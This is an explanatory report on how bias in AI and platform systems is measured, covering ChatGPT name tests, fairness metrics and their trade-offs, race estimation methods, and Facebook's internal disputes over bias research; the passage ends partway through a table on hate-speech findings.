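By 2023, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to remove toxic text from their language models' training data or to score the models' answers, according to a Jigsaw engineer in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 29 research papers that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. These uses could spread Perspective's bias to language models. If a filter wrongly removes harmless text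 about gay people, a chatbot trained on the rest will have read less of it, and a larger share of what it does read about gay people may be hostile or clinical. Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on December 31, 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as one reason that more capable AI has reduced demand for a separate tool.

### Names in ChatGPT, and why chatbots are harder to test

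LinkedIn could compare its results with the share of women in a candidate pool, Sony with the true position of a face, and Jigsaw with a sentence that nobody would call toxic. A chatbot's bedtime story can't be checked this way because the request has no correct answer. The chatbot may also answer the same request differently each time, so one sexist story proves little about the system.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT answers differently when it has the user's name. At the time, it had a name in about 15 percent of chats, often because its memory feature had stored one. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, took 1.1 million English requests that subscribers had made in late 2023 and early 2024. They generated new answers to them, changing only the name.

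One request asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If "Ashley" gets ideas for a nursery and "Anthony" gets ideas for a laboratory, the pair of answers fits a stereotype, but this can happen by chance. If ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time, whatever the name, a quarter of all pairs will fit the stereotype and a quarter will reverse it. The researchers therefore subtracted the reversed pairs from the stereotyped ones, which gives zero when the name makes no difference.

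There were too many answers for people to read, and the chats were private, so the researchers used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to rate the answers. At first, they included which answer had gone to a woman and which to a man. GPT-4o then labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did the same after they swapped the answers. Its ratings improved when the researchers left this information out and had it work out which answer a stereotype would assign to whom. With this method, its ratings of gender stereotypes in a sample of public chats had a correlation of 0.86 with those of human raters, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For stereotypes about Hispanic people, the correlation was only 0.34.

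Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 pairs of answers to random requests, but the rate differed greatly between tasks. For the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was above 2 percent when users asked for a story, while every newer model stayed below 1 percent on every task. Stories give a model the most freedom, so they leave the most room for stereotypes. Deng and colleagues found that many tools for responsible AI are still poorly suited to particular applications. This matters because a chatbot's average score can hide a higher rate of stereotypes on one task.

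The bias probably comes from the text the models first learned from. Developers then train a model further to give the kinds of answers they prefer, partly by rewarding good ones. In the models and tasks the researchers compared, the stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common before the reward stage as after it. The design of the product also mattered. GPT-4o mini gave stereotyped answers about twice as often when the name came from the memory feature as when the user had written it in a profile.

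The low rates are reassuring about names, but people also differ in what they ask about and how they write, and the test changes only the name. Eloundou and colleagues cite research by others that found GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to people described as having weaker English or less education, a difference the name test would not detect.

The affected groups are also harder to list. LinkedIn compared men with women, and Jigsaw listed about 50 words. OpenAI covered two genders and four races, in English, and left out age and disability, among other things. Even FHIBE, which combines age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone into 1,234 groups, has a median of only nine pictures per group, which is usually too few for a reliable result.

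Generated pictures raise the same difficulty. To spot a skew like the one towards lighter skin in Google's Imagen, a tester has to request many pictures and then decide what the mix should be. For pictures of nurses, the standard might be the actual workforce, an even split between men and women, or the mix in the user's own country. The same set of pictures could meet one of these standards and fail the others.

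In a 2025 paper, Xiang and colleagues tested two older models that interpret pictures, CLIP (2021) and BLIP-2 (2023). When the options included gender-neutral labels, CLIP assigned one to 69 percent of people who use "he" and 38 percent of people who use "she", as if men were the default. It also seemed to associate people, especially those of African ancestry, with outdoor settings. CLIP recognised indoor settings more accurately when the researchers covered up the people in the pictures.

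BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, often gave answers such as "because she is a woman" when asked why someone was likeable. When asked what crime someone had committed, a question with no proper answer, it gave toxic replies more often about people of African or Asian ancestry and people with darker skin.

Neither set of results covers the chatbots and image generators that people use in December 2026. OpenAI's six models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the company has since replaced them. The fall in stereotypes between GPT-3.5 Turbo and its successors is a reason to expect newer models to do better on the same test, but it doesn't show that they do, and it isn't evidence about groups that the test left out.

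### What outsiders can detect

Outsiders can find a lot of bias in a product if they can test it with their own examples, but it is harder for them to find bias that depends on what millions of other people saw.

| Kind of bias | What outsiders can test | What needs company data |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | The results of a few searches or advertisements | Who qualified, who saw an offer and who got it |
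| Service | Errors on photographs or recordings they supply | Errors among actual customers |
| Visibility | The feeds of volunteers | Who saw each post, and who would have seen it without ranking |
| Moderation | Scores for sentences they write | Which real posts the software removed |
| Representation | Answers to their own requests | How often stereotypes appear in real chats |

Users found Perspective's fault by testing only a few sentences, and anyone who accepts Sony's conditions can test a vision model on FHIBE. Outsiders can only partly test chatbots this way. OpenAI can't publish its users' chats, but Eloundou and colleagues gave instructions for repeating the experiment with a name in the user's profile. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the memory feature, which had produced the higher rates.

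Feeds are harder for outsiders to study. They can learn what kind of post a feed promotes, but it is much harder to learn who gains from it across a whole country. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* used data from volunteers, including 51 on the far left and 92 on the left or centre-left. It estimated that Twitter raised the visibility of far-left friends' posts to far-left users by 22 percent, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 5 and 43 percent. Another outside study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranking with a newest-first feed and found that the ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side.

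Counts of likes and shares are a poor substitute for data on who saw which posts. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* notes this problem in its data on members of the US Congress. Without knowing how many people saw a post, the researchers could not tell whether it spread because users liked it or because Twitter had shown it to more of them.

Company data also has gaps. Jigsaw did not know the race, religion or sexuality of the people who wrote the comments, so its researchers tested for bias against comments that mentioned gay people but could not test for bias against comments by gay people.

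## How is bias measured, and why can the same data support opposite decisions?

A fairness team usually measures bias by splitting a system's decisions by group and comparing the results. It can compare the groups on several measures, each of which reflects a different idea of fairness. A system can treat two groups equally on one measure and unequally on another, so people who agree on every number may still disagree about whether the system is biased.

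### Four common measures

Suppose a platform uses software to remove posts that break its rules. Removing a post that breaks the rules is a true positive (TP), and removing a harmless post is a false positive (FP). Leaving up a post that breaks the rules is a false negative (FN), and leaving up a harmless post is a true negative (TN). The most common fairness measures are fractions calculated from these counts.

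| Measure | Formula | What equality between groups protects |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all posts | Each group's share of the outcome, whatever its members posted |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | Readers, who get the same protection from violations whichever group wrote them |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Authors of harmless posts, who run the same risk of losing them |
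| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Authors whose posts come down, who face equally strong evidence |

Researchers call equal selection rates demographic parity, or statistical parity.

Who a fairness measure protects depends on what the system decides. Applicants benefit from being selected by hiring software, so equal true-positive rates protect qualified applicants from being overlooked. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, argues that equal selection rates suit decisions about jobs and university places, where the law may require them, but are hard to justify for predicting crime. Recruitment specialists in the United States often use the "80% rule", according to Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. This rule of thumb treats a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as a warning sign.

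### A worked example

Suppose two groups each write 1,000 posts. In group A, 200 posts break the rules, and in group B, 100 do. These shares, 20 percent and 10 percent, are the groups' base rates. In both groups, the software catches 80 percent of the violations and wrongly removes 5 percent of the harmless posts.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B with a lower cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 160 | 80 | 90 |
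| Harmless posts removed | 40 | 45 | 110 |
| Total removed | 200 | 125 | 200 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 12.5% | 20% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 12.2% |
| Precision | 80% | 64% | 45% |

The first two columns show software that passes both error-rate tests and fails the other two. Members of group A can correctly complain that they lose far more posts, and members of group B that 36 percent of their removed posts were harmless, compared with 20 percent for group A. A manager can answer, also correctly, that the software makes mistakes at the same rate for both groups.

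The last column shows what happens if the company decides to remove equal numbers of posts from each group. The software removes posts that score above a cutoff, so engineers lower the cutoff for group B until 200 of its posts come down. Lower-scoring posts break the rules less often, so of the 75 extra posts removed, only 10 are violations and 65 are harmless. Readers see slightly fewer violations, but more than half of the posts removed from group B are now harmless.

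The company could instead aim for equal precision by raising the cutoff for group B. Suppose the software then removes 75 of group B's posts, 60 of them correctly. Precision reaches 80 percent, but the software now misses 40 violations, up from 20.

Even a single measure can give two answers, depending on whether an analyst counts the posts removed or the posts that stay up. Group B's removal rate is 62.5 percent of group A's, which would fail a four-fifths test. The shares of posts that stay up are 80 percent for group A and 87.5 percent for group B, a ratio of 91 percent, which would pass. Companies also define the measures differently. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a LinkedIn test whose "false positive rate" divides the false positives by everyone in the group. On that definition, the two groups' rates would be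 4 percent and 4.5 percent, not 5 percent each.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict comes from the base rates. Call a group's base rate p and its number of posts N. Then pN posts break the rules, and the software correctly removes p·TPR·N of them. The other (1 − p)N posts are harmless, and it wrongly removes (1 − p)·FPR·N of those. Precision is the correct removals divided by all removals, so N cancels out:

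precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

For group A this gives 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 80 percent. For group B it gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64 percent. The error rates are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from p. Group B has fewer violations to catch and more harmless posts to remove by mistake. The selection rate, which is the bottom of the fraction, differs for the same reason.

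Chouldechova rearranged the formula to show what equal precision costs:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true-positive rate, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false-positive rate. In the example, if engineers raised the software's precision for group B to 80 percent while it still caught 80 percent of violations, its false-positive rate for that group would have to fall to 2.2 percent. A harmless post from group A would then be more than twice as likely to be removed as one from group B.

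Chouldechova concluded that when base rates differ between groups, a system with equal precision for each group can't also have equal false-positive and false-negative rates. An exception is a system that makes no false positives, but few real systems achieve this.

Different reoffending rates help explain the argument over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants and found support for both claims. In those data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, a tool with equal precision and equal true-positive rates for both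 groups would have a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

The mathematics doesn't make the outcome just. A defendant wrongly rated high risk may face higher bail or a longer sentence. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The base rates are also open to dispute because arrest records are skewed.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give a probability, not a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

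- **Calibration within groups.** Among the people in each group who get a score of, say, 30 percent, 30 percent turn out to be positive cases.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who turn out to be positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who turn out to be negative cases have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. If the conditions hold approximately, one of those two exceptions must also hold approximately. The proof covers any method of assigning scores, so replacing the software with a human judge would not avoid the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend one condition over the others.

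These results rule out perfect equality on every measure, but a company can still shrink the gaps. If the software in the example caught 95 percent of violations and wrongly removed 1 percent of harmless posts, its precision would be 96 percent for group A and 91 percent for group B, narrowing the gap from 16 points to about 5.

Many biases involve no conflict between measures of fairness. After Gender Shades, IBM trained its face software on more representative pictures and reportedly cut its error rate for darker-skinned women almost tenfold, according to *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021). The paper also describes a health care model that used patients' expected costs to estimate how much care they needed. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, who tended to incur lower costs than equally sick white patients. The remedy was a better prediction target,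 which did not require choosing between definitions of fairness. Executives who cite the impossibility results to excuse such errors are misusing them.

### Facebook's test of borderline cases

Bakalar and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, wanted the company to start by deciding how bad each kind of moderation mistake is, rather than by requiring equal removal rates or equal error rates. If missing a violation is c times as bad as removing a harmless post, removing a post does less harm than leaving it up once the chance of a violation exceeds 1 / (1 + c).

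Suppose a doctor considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as needless chemotherapy. The doctor should then treat every patient whose chance of having cancer is above 20 percent. If men get this cancer less often than women, fewer men will pass that threshold, but the threshold stays the same. Moving it to equalise the error rates would give at least one sex worse treatment without helping the other.

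The Facebook team applied this to posts by estimating how many of those scoring close to the cutoff broke the rules. Suppose 60 percent of group A's borderline posts are violations, but only 40 percent of group B's. The software is then removing group B's posts on weaker evidence. In the worked example, the 75 extra posts removed from group B had a 13 percent chance of being violations. Removing them makes sense only if missing a violation is at least 6.5 times as bad as removing a harmless post.

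The team's best argument against comparing error rates is that easy cases distort them. If group B also posted 900 birthday greetings, which no software would remove, its false-positive rate would fall from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, even though the software handled the hard-to-judge posts no differently. People could also exploit a rule that required equal false-negative rates. If abusers in one group posted a lot of obvious harassment, the software would catch it and the group's false-negative rate would drop. To restore equality, the platform would have to let more of the group's subtler abuse through.

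The borderline test has weaknesses too. It shows whether two groups face the same standard, but not whether the software is equally good at telling harassment from banter in both. It also depends on people having labelled the posts correctly. If the labellers are quicker to call group A's jokes harassment, the test will count their biased labels as correct. And it justifies equal cutoffs only if mistakes are equally harmful in both groups. Bakalar and colleagues accept that they may not be, and leave that decision to the company's policymakers.

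### Missing data on race and other attributes

A company can't compute any of these measures unless it knows, or can estimate, who belongs to each group. Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 people who did or advised on fairness work, and almost all called missing demographic data a significant barrier. Most companies that gathered their own data knew their users' age and gender, but few outside employment, health care and some parts of finance knew their race. A product manager at a social media company said people asked "Where's race?" whenever the team presented an assessment.

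The law explains some of this. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to "special" categories of data, which include race but not age or gender. In the United States, lenders must collect data on race for mortgages but are almost entirely barred from collecting it for other credit. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) explains that the credit restriction was originally meant to prevent intentional discrimination. The restriction also makes accidental discrimination harder to detect.

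Few of the people Andrus and colleagues interviewed thought European law banned collecting race outright, and guidance from the British regulator allowed it for detecting bias. But company lawyers tended to be cautious. Some feared that if a company measured discrimination and then failed to fix it, plaintiffs could use the results in court. Others worried about bad press, since a company already distrusted over privacy would now be asking users for their race. These risks are real, but they also give a company a respectable reason not to find out whether its product discriminates.

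Asking users directly produces incomplete data. Only about 6 percent of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically, but although the corrected figures showed which group was worse off, they did not reliably show by how much. Questions about sexual orientation have the same problem, because people who fear discrimination have good reason to leave them blank.

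Companies therefore often estimate race. The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which the RAND Corporation developed, according to *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It combines census figures on surnames and on where people live. For each racial group, an analyst multiplies the share of people with a given surname who belong to the group by the share of the group that lives in a given postal area. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the probability that a person with that surname in that area belongs to each group.

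Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a postal area is home to 0.03 percent of Black Americans and 0.01 percent of white Americans. Multiplying the surname and area figures for each group gives a ratio of three to one, so someone with that surname in that area has an estimated 75 percent chance of being Black. When LinkedIn averages results, it gives that member a weight of 0.75 in the Black average and 0.25 in the white average, and never assigns the member to one race. Meta assigned people to a group if their probability was above 50 percent, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). Meta's simpler method loses information because it treats a 51 percent chance the same as a 99 percent chance.

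BISG assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames have nothing to do with where they live. Osoba and colleagues concede that this is probably false. They also rely on 2010 census tables and six broad racial categories.

Such errors often hide bias. Suppose a product fails for 10 percent of Black users and 5 percent of white users, but a quarter of the people in each estimated group really belong to the other. The measured failure rates will be 8.75 percent and 6.25 percent, so the measured gap is half the real one. This assumes that the wrongly classified people are typical of their race. If they aren't, the measured gap could be too small or too large. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that methods for estimating missing attributes may even amplify biases already in the data. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found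 that missing labels can change not only the size of the gap an audit reports but also which remedy it selects.

Many practitioners also object to guessing someone's race at all. A recruitment specialist told Andrus and colleagues that their company would be "deeply opposed" to it, and someone at a social media company would accept it only with a user's fully informed consent. Another problem was that laws letting people request their data might require a company to show users its guesses about them. A guess can still be the right measure, for example when users discriminate against each other by appearance, because the race that others perceive then matters more than the race a person would report.

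Companies have tried to meet the privacy objections with encryption. At LinkedIn, the responsible AI team holds the race estimates and the product team holds the results of the system being tested. Software encrypts both sets, matches them and calculates totals, so neither team sees an individual's race alongside that person's results. LinkedIn then deletes the individual records. Meta (2023) reported that Instagram users could volunteer their race in a survey that split each encrypted answer among several outside institutions, so that nobody, including the company, could read it. Meta has also used BISG on housing advertisements, as part of a legal settlement.

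*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* questions whether Meta's estimates need so much protection, since anyone who knows a person's surname and postal code can make the same guess. It also found that the privacy measures made Meta's system harder to audit. The criticism is persuasive for estimates based only on public tables but much less so for survey answers, which users gave in confidence.

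### What the toolkits compute

Engineers usually use software to calculate fairness measures, such as the free toolkits Fairlearn, from Microsoft, and AI Fairness 360, from IBM. These take a model's predictions, the correct answers and each person's group, and compute the differences between groups. In the worked example, Fairlearn can report the gap between the highest and lowest selection rates, which is 7.5 points, and the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, which is zero. AI Fairness 360 offers similar measures, along with ratios of selection rates. Both toolkits also include methods for reducing a gap by changing how engineers train a model or turn its scores into decisions.

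Facebook built its own toolkit, Fairness Flow, in 2018. According to Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021), the toolkit checks whether the data includes enough examples from each group, how accurate the model is for each group, and whether the model systematically overestimates or underestimates any of them. It also reports how confident an engineer can be in the results.

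Fairness Flow can also test the people who label posts. It compares their labels with experts' labels for the same posts, then uses signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to separate two explanations for any difference. Labellers may find one group's posts harder to judge, or they may hold that group to a stricter standard. The experts can be biased too, as Facebook acknowledged, and the test would not reveal a prejudice they shared with the labellers.

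Facebook's product teams could choose whether to use Fairness Flow and which measures to apply, so a team that expected an awkward result could skip the tool. The company said in 2021 that it wanted to make fairness assessments compulsory eventually. Fairness Flow also could not analyse every type of model, and outside experts criticised it in VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient*.

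Toolkits became much more common in industry after 2022, but many of their users don't understand the measures. In their review of research on the industry, Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, which leaves every proxy for sex in place. Others ran every measure in a toolkit and then used the ones they picked to justify the model. In the worked example, an engineer who did this could truthfully report that the true-positive and false-positive rates were identical and leave out the 16-point gap in precision.

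Scores also help fairness staff get attention. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) describes a product manager who graded models from 1 to 10 because engineers "just don't like low scores". Another product manager found that toolkit figures made it easier to talk to data scientists, but admitted that the figures lost much of what fairness meant. A single score can help start a conversation, but it may encourage engineers to improve the score without improving the product for the people it fails.

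Bakalar and colleagues are also sceptical of methods that correct a gap automatically. These usually make a model less accurate overall. They can also hide the cause of the gap, such as missing training data or a badly chosen target, so engineers may stop looking for it.

### What a measurement leaves to judgment

Before testing a model, someone has to decide which groups to compare, because a model may look acceptable for Black people and for women but still fail Black women. Someone must also decide what counts as a violation, whose labels to trust, which measure to use, and how large a gap must be to matter. LinkedIn treats a difference as evidence of bias only when the groups' margins of error don't overlap. This guards against false alarms, but margins are wide for small groups, so a serious gap affecting few people can go unflagged.

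These choices let each side of a dispute pick a measure that supports its position. A researcher who wants to change the software in the worked example can point to precision, and an executive who wants to keep it can point to error rates. An executive who is more worried about complaints from group A can use selection rates to support a change that makes things worse for group B. Facebook had a dispute of this kind over whether fairness required its misinformation rules to affect conservatives and liberals equally. More data would not resolve such a disagreement, because the two sides want to protect different people.

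Some arguments about measures are made in bad faith, and the order of events can help show which. If a team agrees on its groups, measure and acceptable gap before seeing any results, it is harder for anyone to pick a flattering number afterwards. Teams often skip this step. Boufaied and colleagues found that the developers they interviewed struggled with unclear definitions of fairness, and they cite a sample requirement that a loan system treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background". A developer could meet that requirement using almost any of the measures above, and a manager could later use a different one to reject the result.

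## What happened when Facebook's researchers found bias?

Between 2018 and 2020, Facebook executives narrowed the fairness team's work, reportedly stopped a study of racial bias on Instagram, and rejected most of a plan to change how software removed hate speech. The public knows about these decisions from internal documents and from current and former employees, most of whom spoke to reporters anonymously.

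### The engagement test

Facebook judged its models largely by engagement, or how much people use a product, measured in visits, time, likes, comments or shares. Engagement had been the "lodestar" of Facebook's system for years, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020). One of the company's many measures of engagement was the share of users who had logged in on six of the previous seven days.

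Krishna Gade, who managed the news feed's engineers from 2016 to 2018, told Hao that they tested each new model on a small share of users and measured how it changed likes, comments and shares. If it reduced engagement too much, they discarded it. Otherwise they released it and kept watching the figures. When likes or comments fell, the engineers looked for the cause and decided whether any models needed retraining.

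Moderation models went through the same engagement test as ranking models, so a model that correctly removed hateful posts could fail because people had been commenting on them. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, acknowledged part of the problem in November 2018. He published a simplified chart showing that posts got more engagement the closer they came to breaking the rules, and proposed using AI to find such posts and show them to fewer people. Hao does not report how large a drop in engagement made a model fail, so it is hard to tell how often the test eliminated one that would have reduced harm.

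Some employees proposed accepting a fall in engagement. In 2017 Chris Cox, then the chief product officer, backed a task force called Common Ground, which studied whether the pursuit of engagement was making users more polarised and found a correlation. In a mid-2018 document it suggested remedies such as recommending a wider range of groups to join, and conceded that some of its ideas were "antigrowth". Facebook did not adopt most of them, and the task force disbanded. Facebook later replied that the Wall Street Journal had picked out isolated cases, and pointed to other steps it had taken, such as ranking posts from friends and family above news.

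A former AI researcher told Hao about a similar proposal. His team had found that users who posted melancholy content could easily end up seeing more and more of it, and had suggested that the ranking models optimise for more than engagement for these users. Leaders hesitated, he said, and employees whose pay depended on finishing projects learned to drop the ones that met resistance. Facebook said it could find no documentation for this proposal, so his account is the only evidence for it.

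### How the Society and AI Lab came to concentrate on bias

The Society and AI Lab (SAIL) could at first choose its own problems. Its five founding members came from different parts of Facebook. One of them, the research scientist Isabel Kloumann, brought an early version of the tool that became Fairness Flow.

The team expected to begin by writing guidelines for product teams. Its members hoped that it would eventually evaluate AI projects across the company and stop those that broke the guidelines, a power that few fairness teams have had. They also discussed polarisation. A former leader in Facebook's AI organisation who attended some of the early meetings told Hao that one idea was to use software to identify comments that expressed extreme views and hide them unless a user chose to see them. Other former employees said it was hard to get money or support for work that did not help Facebook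 grow, and many of the team's ideas never got beyond discussion.

In late August 2018, Donald Trump and other Republican leaders accused Facebook, Twitter and Google of suppressing conservatives, and the hashtag #StopTheBias spread quickly. Hao notes that the charge against Facebook's moderators was later debunked. On September 20, Zuckerberg met Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, SAIL's leader, for the first time since the team began. Zuckerberg wanted to hear everything he had learned about AI bias and how to remove it from the content-moderation models. After the meeting, bias became the team's top priority, and the team got more money and staff. Rachad Alao, who became its engineering director the following April, said the leadership had been "very, very pushy" about expanding the work.

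Executives wanted the team to look for bias and did not reject a finding in this case. Facebook was running thousands of models and had checked almost none of them. In 2020 the team merged with a privacy team to form Responsible AI, but it never received a mandate to work on the rest of its subject, the recommendation systems that spread misinformation and extreme content. Quiñonero Candela told Hao that this was the job of other teams and that his own could not study everything. A spokesperson said that several teams shared the work because each knew its own part of the platform. Hao then went through Facebook's full list of initiatives on such problems and found no team with that mandate.

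SAIL did not become the company's gatekeeper either. Relman Colfax's *Civil Rights Audit Final Report*, which outside auditors completed in July 2020, notes that Fairness Flow was optional, unavailable to some teams and little used. In December 2019 Facebook had also begun a trial in which product teams could consult specialists about fairness, but a team had to spot a possible problem before it would know to ask. The auditors urged Facebook to make fairness checks compulsory for every team that built models. They said they could not judge how well the trials worked, partly because they lacked full access to the details.

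### Two ideas of fairness in misinformation models

While SAIL was developing its tools, Facebook's policy staff were running their own fairness checks. Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global public policy, was the company's most senior Republican. In 2016, after Republicans complained of bias, his team began reviewing the models that detected misinformation to make sure they did not penalise conservatives disproportionately.

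According to a former researcher whose work went through these reviews, the policy team used the roughly 200 "traits" that Facebook attached to each user's profile. Users had supplied some of these, and software had estimated others, including race, political leaning and level of education. The team combined traits to identify users with largely conservative interests, such as people who engaged with conservative pages, and then analysed how a model would affect their posts.

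The Responsible AI team later wrote a case study on this question for Fairness Flow's documentation, advising that a fair model need not affect conservatives and liberals equally. If conservatives posted a larger share of misinformation, "as judged by public consensus", the model should flag a larger share of their posts, and the same applied to liberals. Members of Kaplan's team held instead that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals. The former researcher said these members once blocked a detector of medical misinformation because it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, and would not allow its release until the researchers had removed the difference in its effect on the two groups.

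Suppose 10 percent of one group's posts about vaccines are false and 4 percent of another's, and a detector catches 80 percent of the false posts in each. It will flag 8 percent of the first group's posts and 3.2 percent of the second's. To lower the first group's rate to 3.2 percent, engineers would have to let the detector miss more than two-thirds of that group's false posts. The researcher said that a model changed in this way "would have literally no impact on the actual problem". That is probably an exaggeration, since the detector would still catch some false posts, but it would catch a smaller share of them in the group that had more.

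The policy team had a legitimate worry, because the test in the documentation would not show whether the people who labelled posts as false were harder on conservatives. Public consensus is also an unreliable standard for a new medical question. A large difference between the groups is therefore a good reason to check the labels, but not to block the model regardless of what the check shows.

Hao's only source for the blocked detector is the unnamed researcher, and she quotes no document about it. A spokesman for Kaplan's team would not comment on the record about retraining misinformation models. He denied any pattern and said that newspapers had mischaracterised individual cases. Hao's magazine, MIT Technology Review, also corrected her article to say that Kaplan himself had never used Fairness Flow. Many of the disputes took place before Facebook adopted the tool, so the policy staff were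 often not defying existing guidance.

### Suspended accounts on Instagram

In 2019 Instagram, which Facebook owns, was preparing new thresholds for the software that automatically disabled accounts for bullying and other offences, and Facebook researchers examined them. The new thresholds would have disabled accounts about 50 percent more often among users whose activity on the app suggested they were Black than among those whose activity suggested they were white, according to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*. The article summarised a July 2020 report by NBC News, which spoke to two current employees and one former one.

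These employees said that when they reported the result, their managers told them to stop studying racial bias in the system and not to share the finding with colleagues. More than half a dozen other current and former employees told NBC that management had repeatedly dismissed research on racial bias in moderation.

ETCentric's *Facebook Greenlights Equity Teams to Study Algorithmic Bias*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says the finding led Instagram to adjust the thresholds. Business Insider's *Black Instagram users were 50% more likely than white users to have* (2020) adds that Instagram launched a slightly different version of the tool but barred employees from researching whether it was biased. If both are right, managers acted on the finding by changing the tool, but then stopped employees from checking whether the change had worked.

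Facebook objected to the researchers' method but did not deny that managers had told them to stop. The company did not ask users for their race, so the researchers had relied on "multicultural affinity", a label that Facebook inferred from what people did on the platform. Facebook called this an unreliable substitute for race. Under the 2019 rule, research on race needed approval from the "M-Team", a group of senior executives that included Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer. Facebook said it required this approval to make sure that employees did the research responsibly. Alex Schultz, the vice president for growth and analytics, denied that Facebook had ignored research and said it had added standards for rigour and ethics.

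The objection has some merit. A white user who follows Black musicians and often posts about racism might be labelled as having an affinity with Black culture, while a Black user with other interests might not. If the software wrongly flagged posts about racism as abuse, the measured gap would partly reflect what people wrote about rather than their race. That error would still be worth fixing, but it would be a different problem from bias based on a user's race.

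The published figure also leaves out the underlying rates, so "50 percent higher" could mean 3 disabled accounts in every 10,000 instead of 2, or 3,000 instead of 2,000. It doesn't show how many of the disabled accounts had broken the rules either, so it can't establish that the software made more mistakes about Black users.

These are all reasons to do a better study, but Facebook's managers had apparently ended the only study. If Hao's source is right, Facebook's policy staff were meanwhile using estimated traits to look for bias against conservatives, so the company was stricter about employees using estimates to study race than to study politics.

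Facebook changed its position in the summer of 2020, during an advertising boycott over its handling of hate and the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. In the week of NBC's report, the company confirmed that it was creating teams to study how its products affected minority groups. By September, Instagram had a dedicated Equity team that would work with Responsible AI on algorithmic fairness, according to *An Update on Our Equity Work* by Mosseri (2020), the head of Instagram. But the parent company, by then called Meta, did not say until November 2021 that it would look into whether its platforms treated users differently by race, according to MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently* (2021).

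### The hate speech that users found worst

Black users had complained to Facebook for years that it left up racist abuse but suspended people who described their experience of racism. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020), in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, describe an internal study called Project Vibe, for which an outside firm interviewed Black users in their homes in three American cities. Black employees had pushed for the study and worked on it alongside their normal jobs.

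Project Vibe finished in early 2018. Mark Luckie, a manager who had taken part, used its data to propose partnerships with Black influencers and the hiring of more Black staff. Three people told him the proposal would not go ahead. He said the results "reflected so negatively on Facebook" that the company did not want the study to circulate. Facebook said that it had followed up many of the proposals under another name, starting in February 2019, and had shared the analysis more widely in 2020.

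A much larger team then spent two years on a project called "worst of the worst", or WoW. In 2019 the team ran an online survey in which more than 10,000 users rated 75 examples of hate speech from Facebook. The researchers also travelled to Southern states to question white conservatives, who gave similar answers. Two people involved told The Washington Post that the team had sought out conservatives because it expected objections from Facebook's leaders.

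Documents that the Post obtained show how poorly the software's removals matched what users found most harmful:

| Evidence | Targets |
|---|---|
| The ten posts that users rated worst in the survey | Black people in five, LGBTQ people in two, and women, Mexicans and white people in the other three |
| Posts that users reported as most harmful in 2019 | Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ people or Jews in 55 percent |
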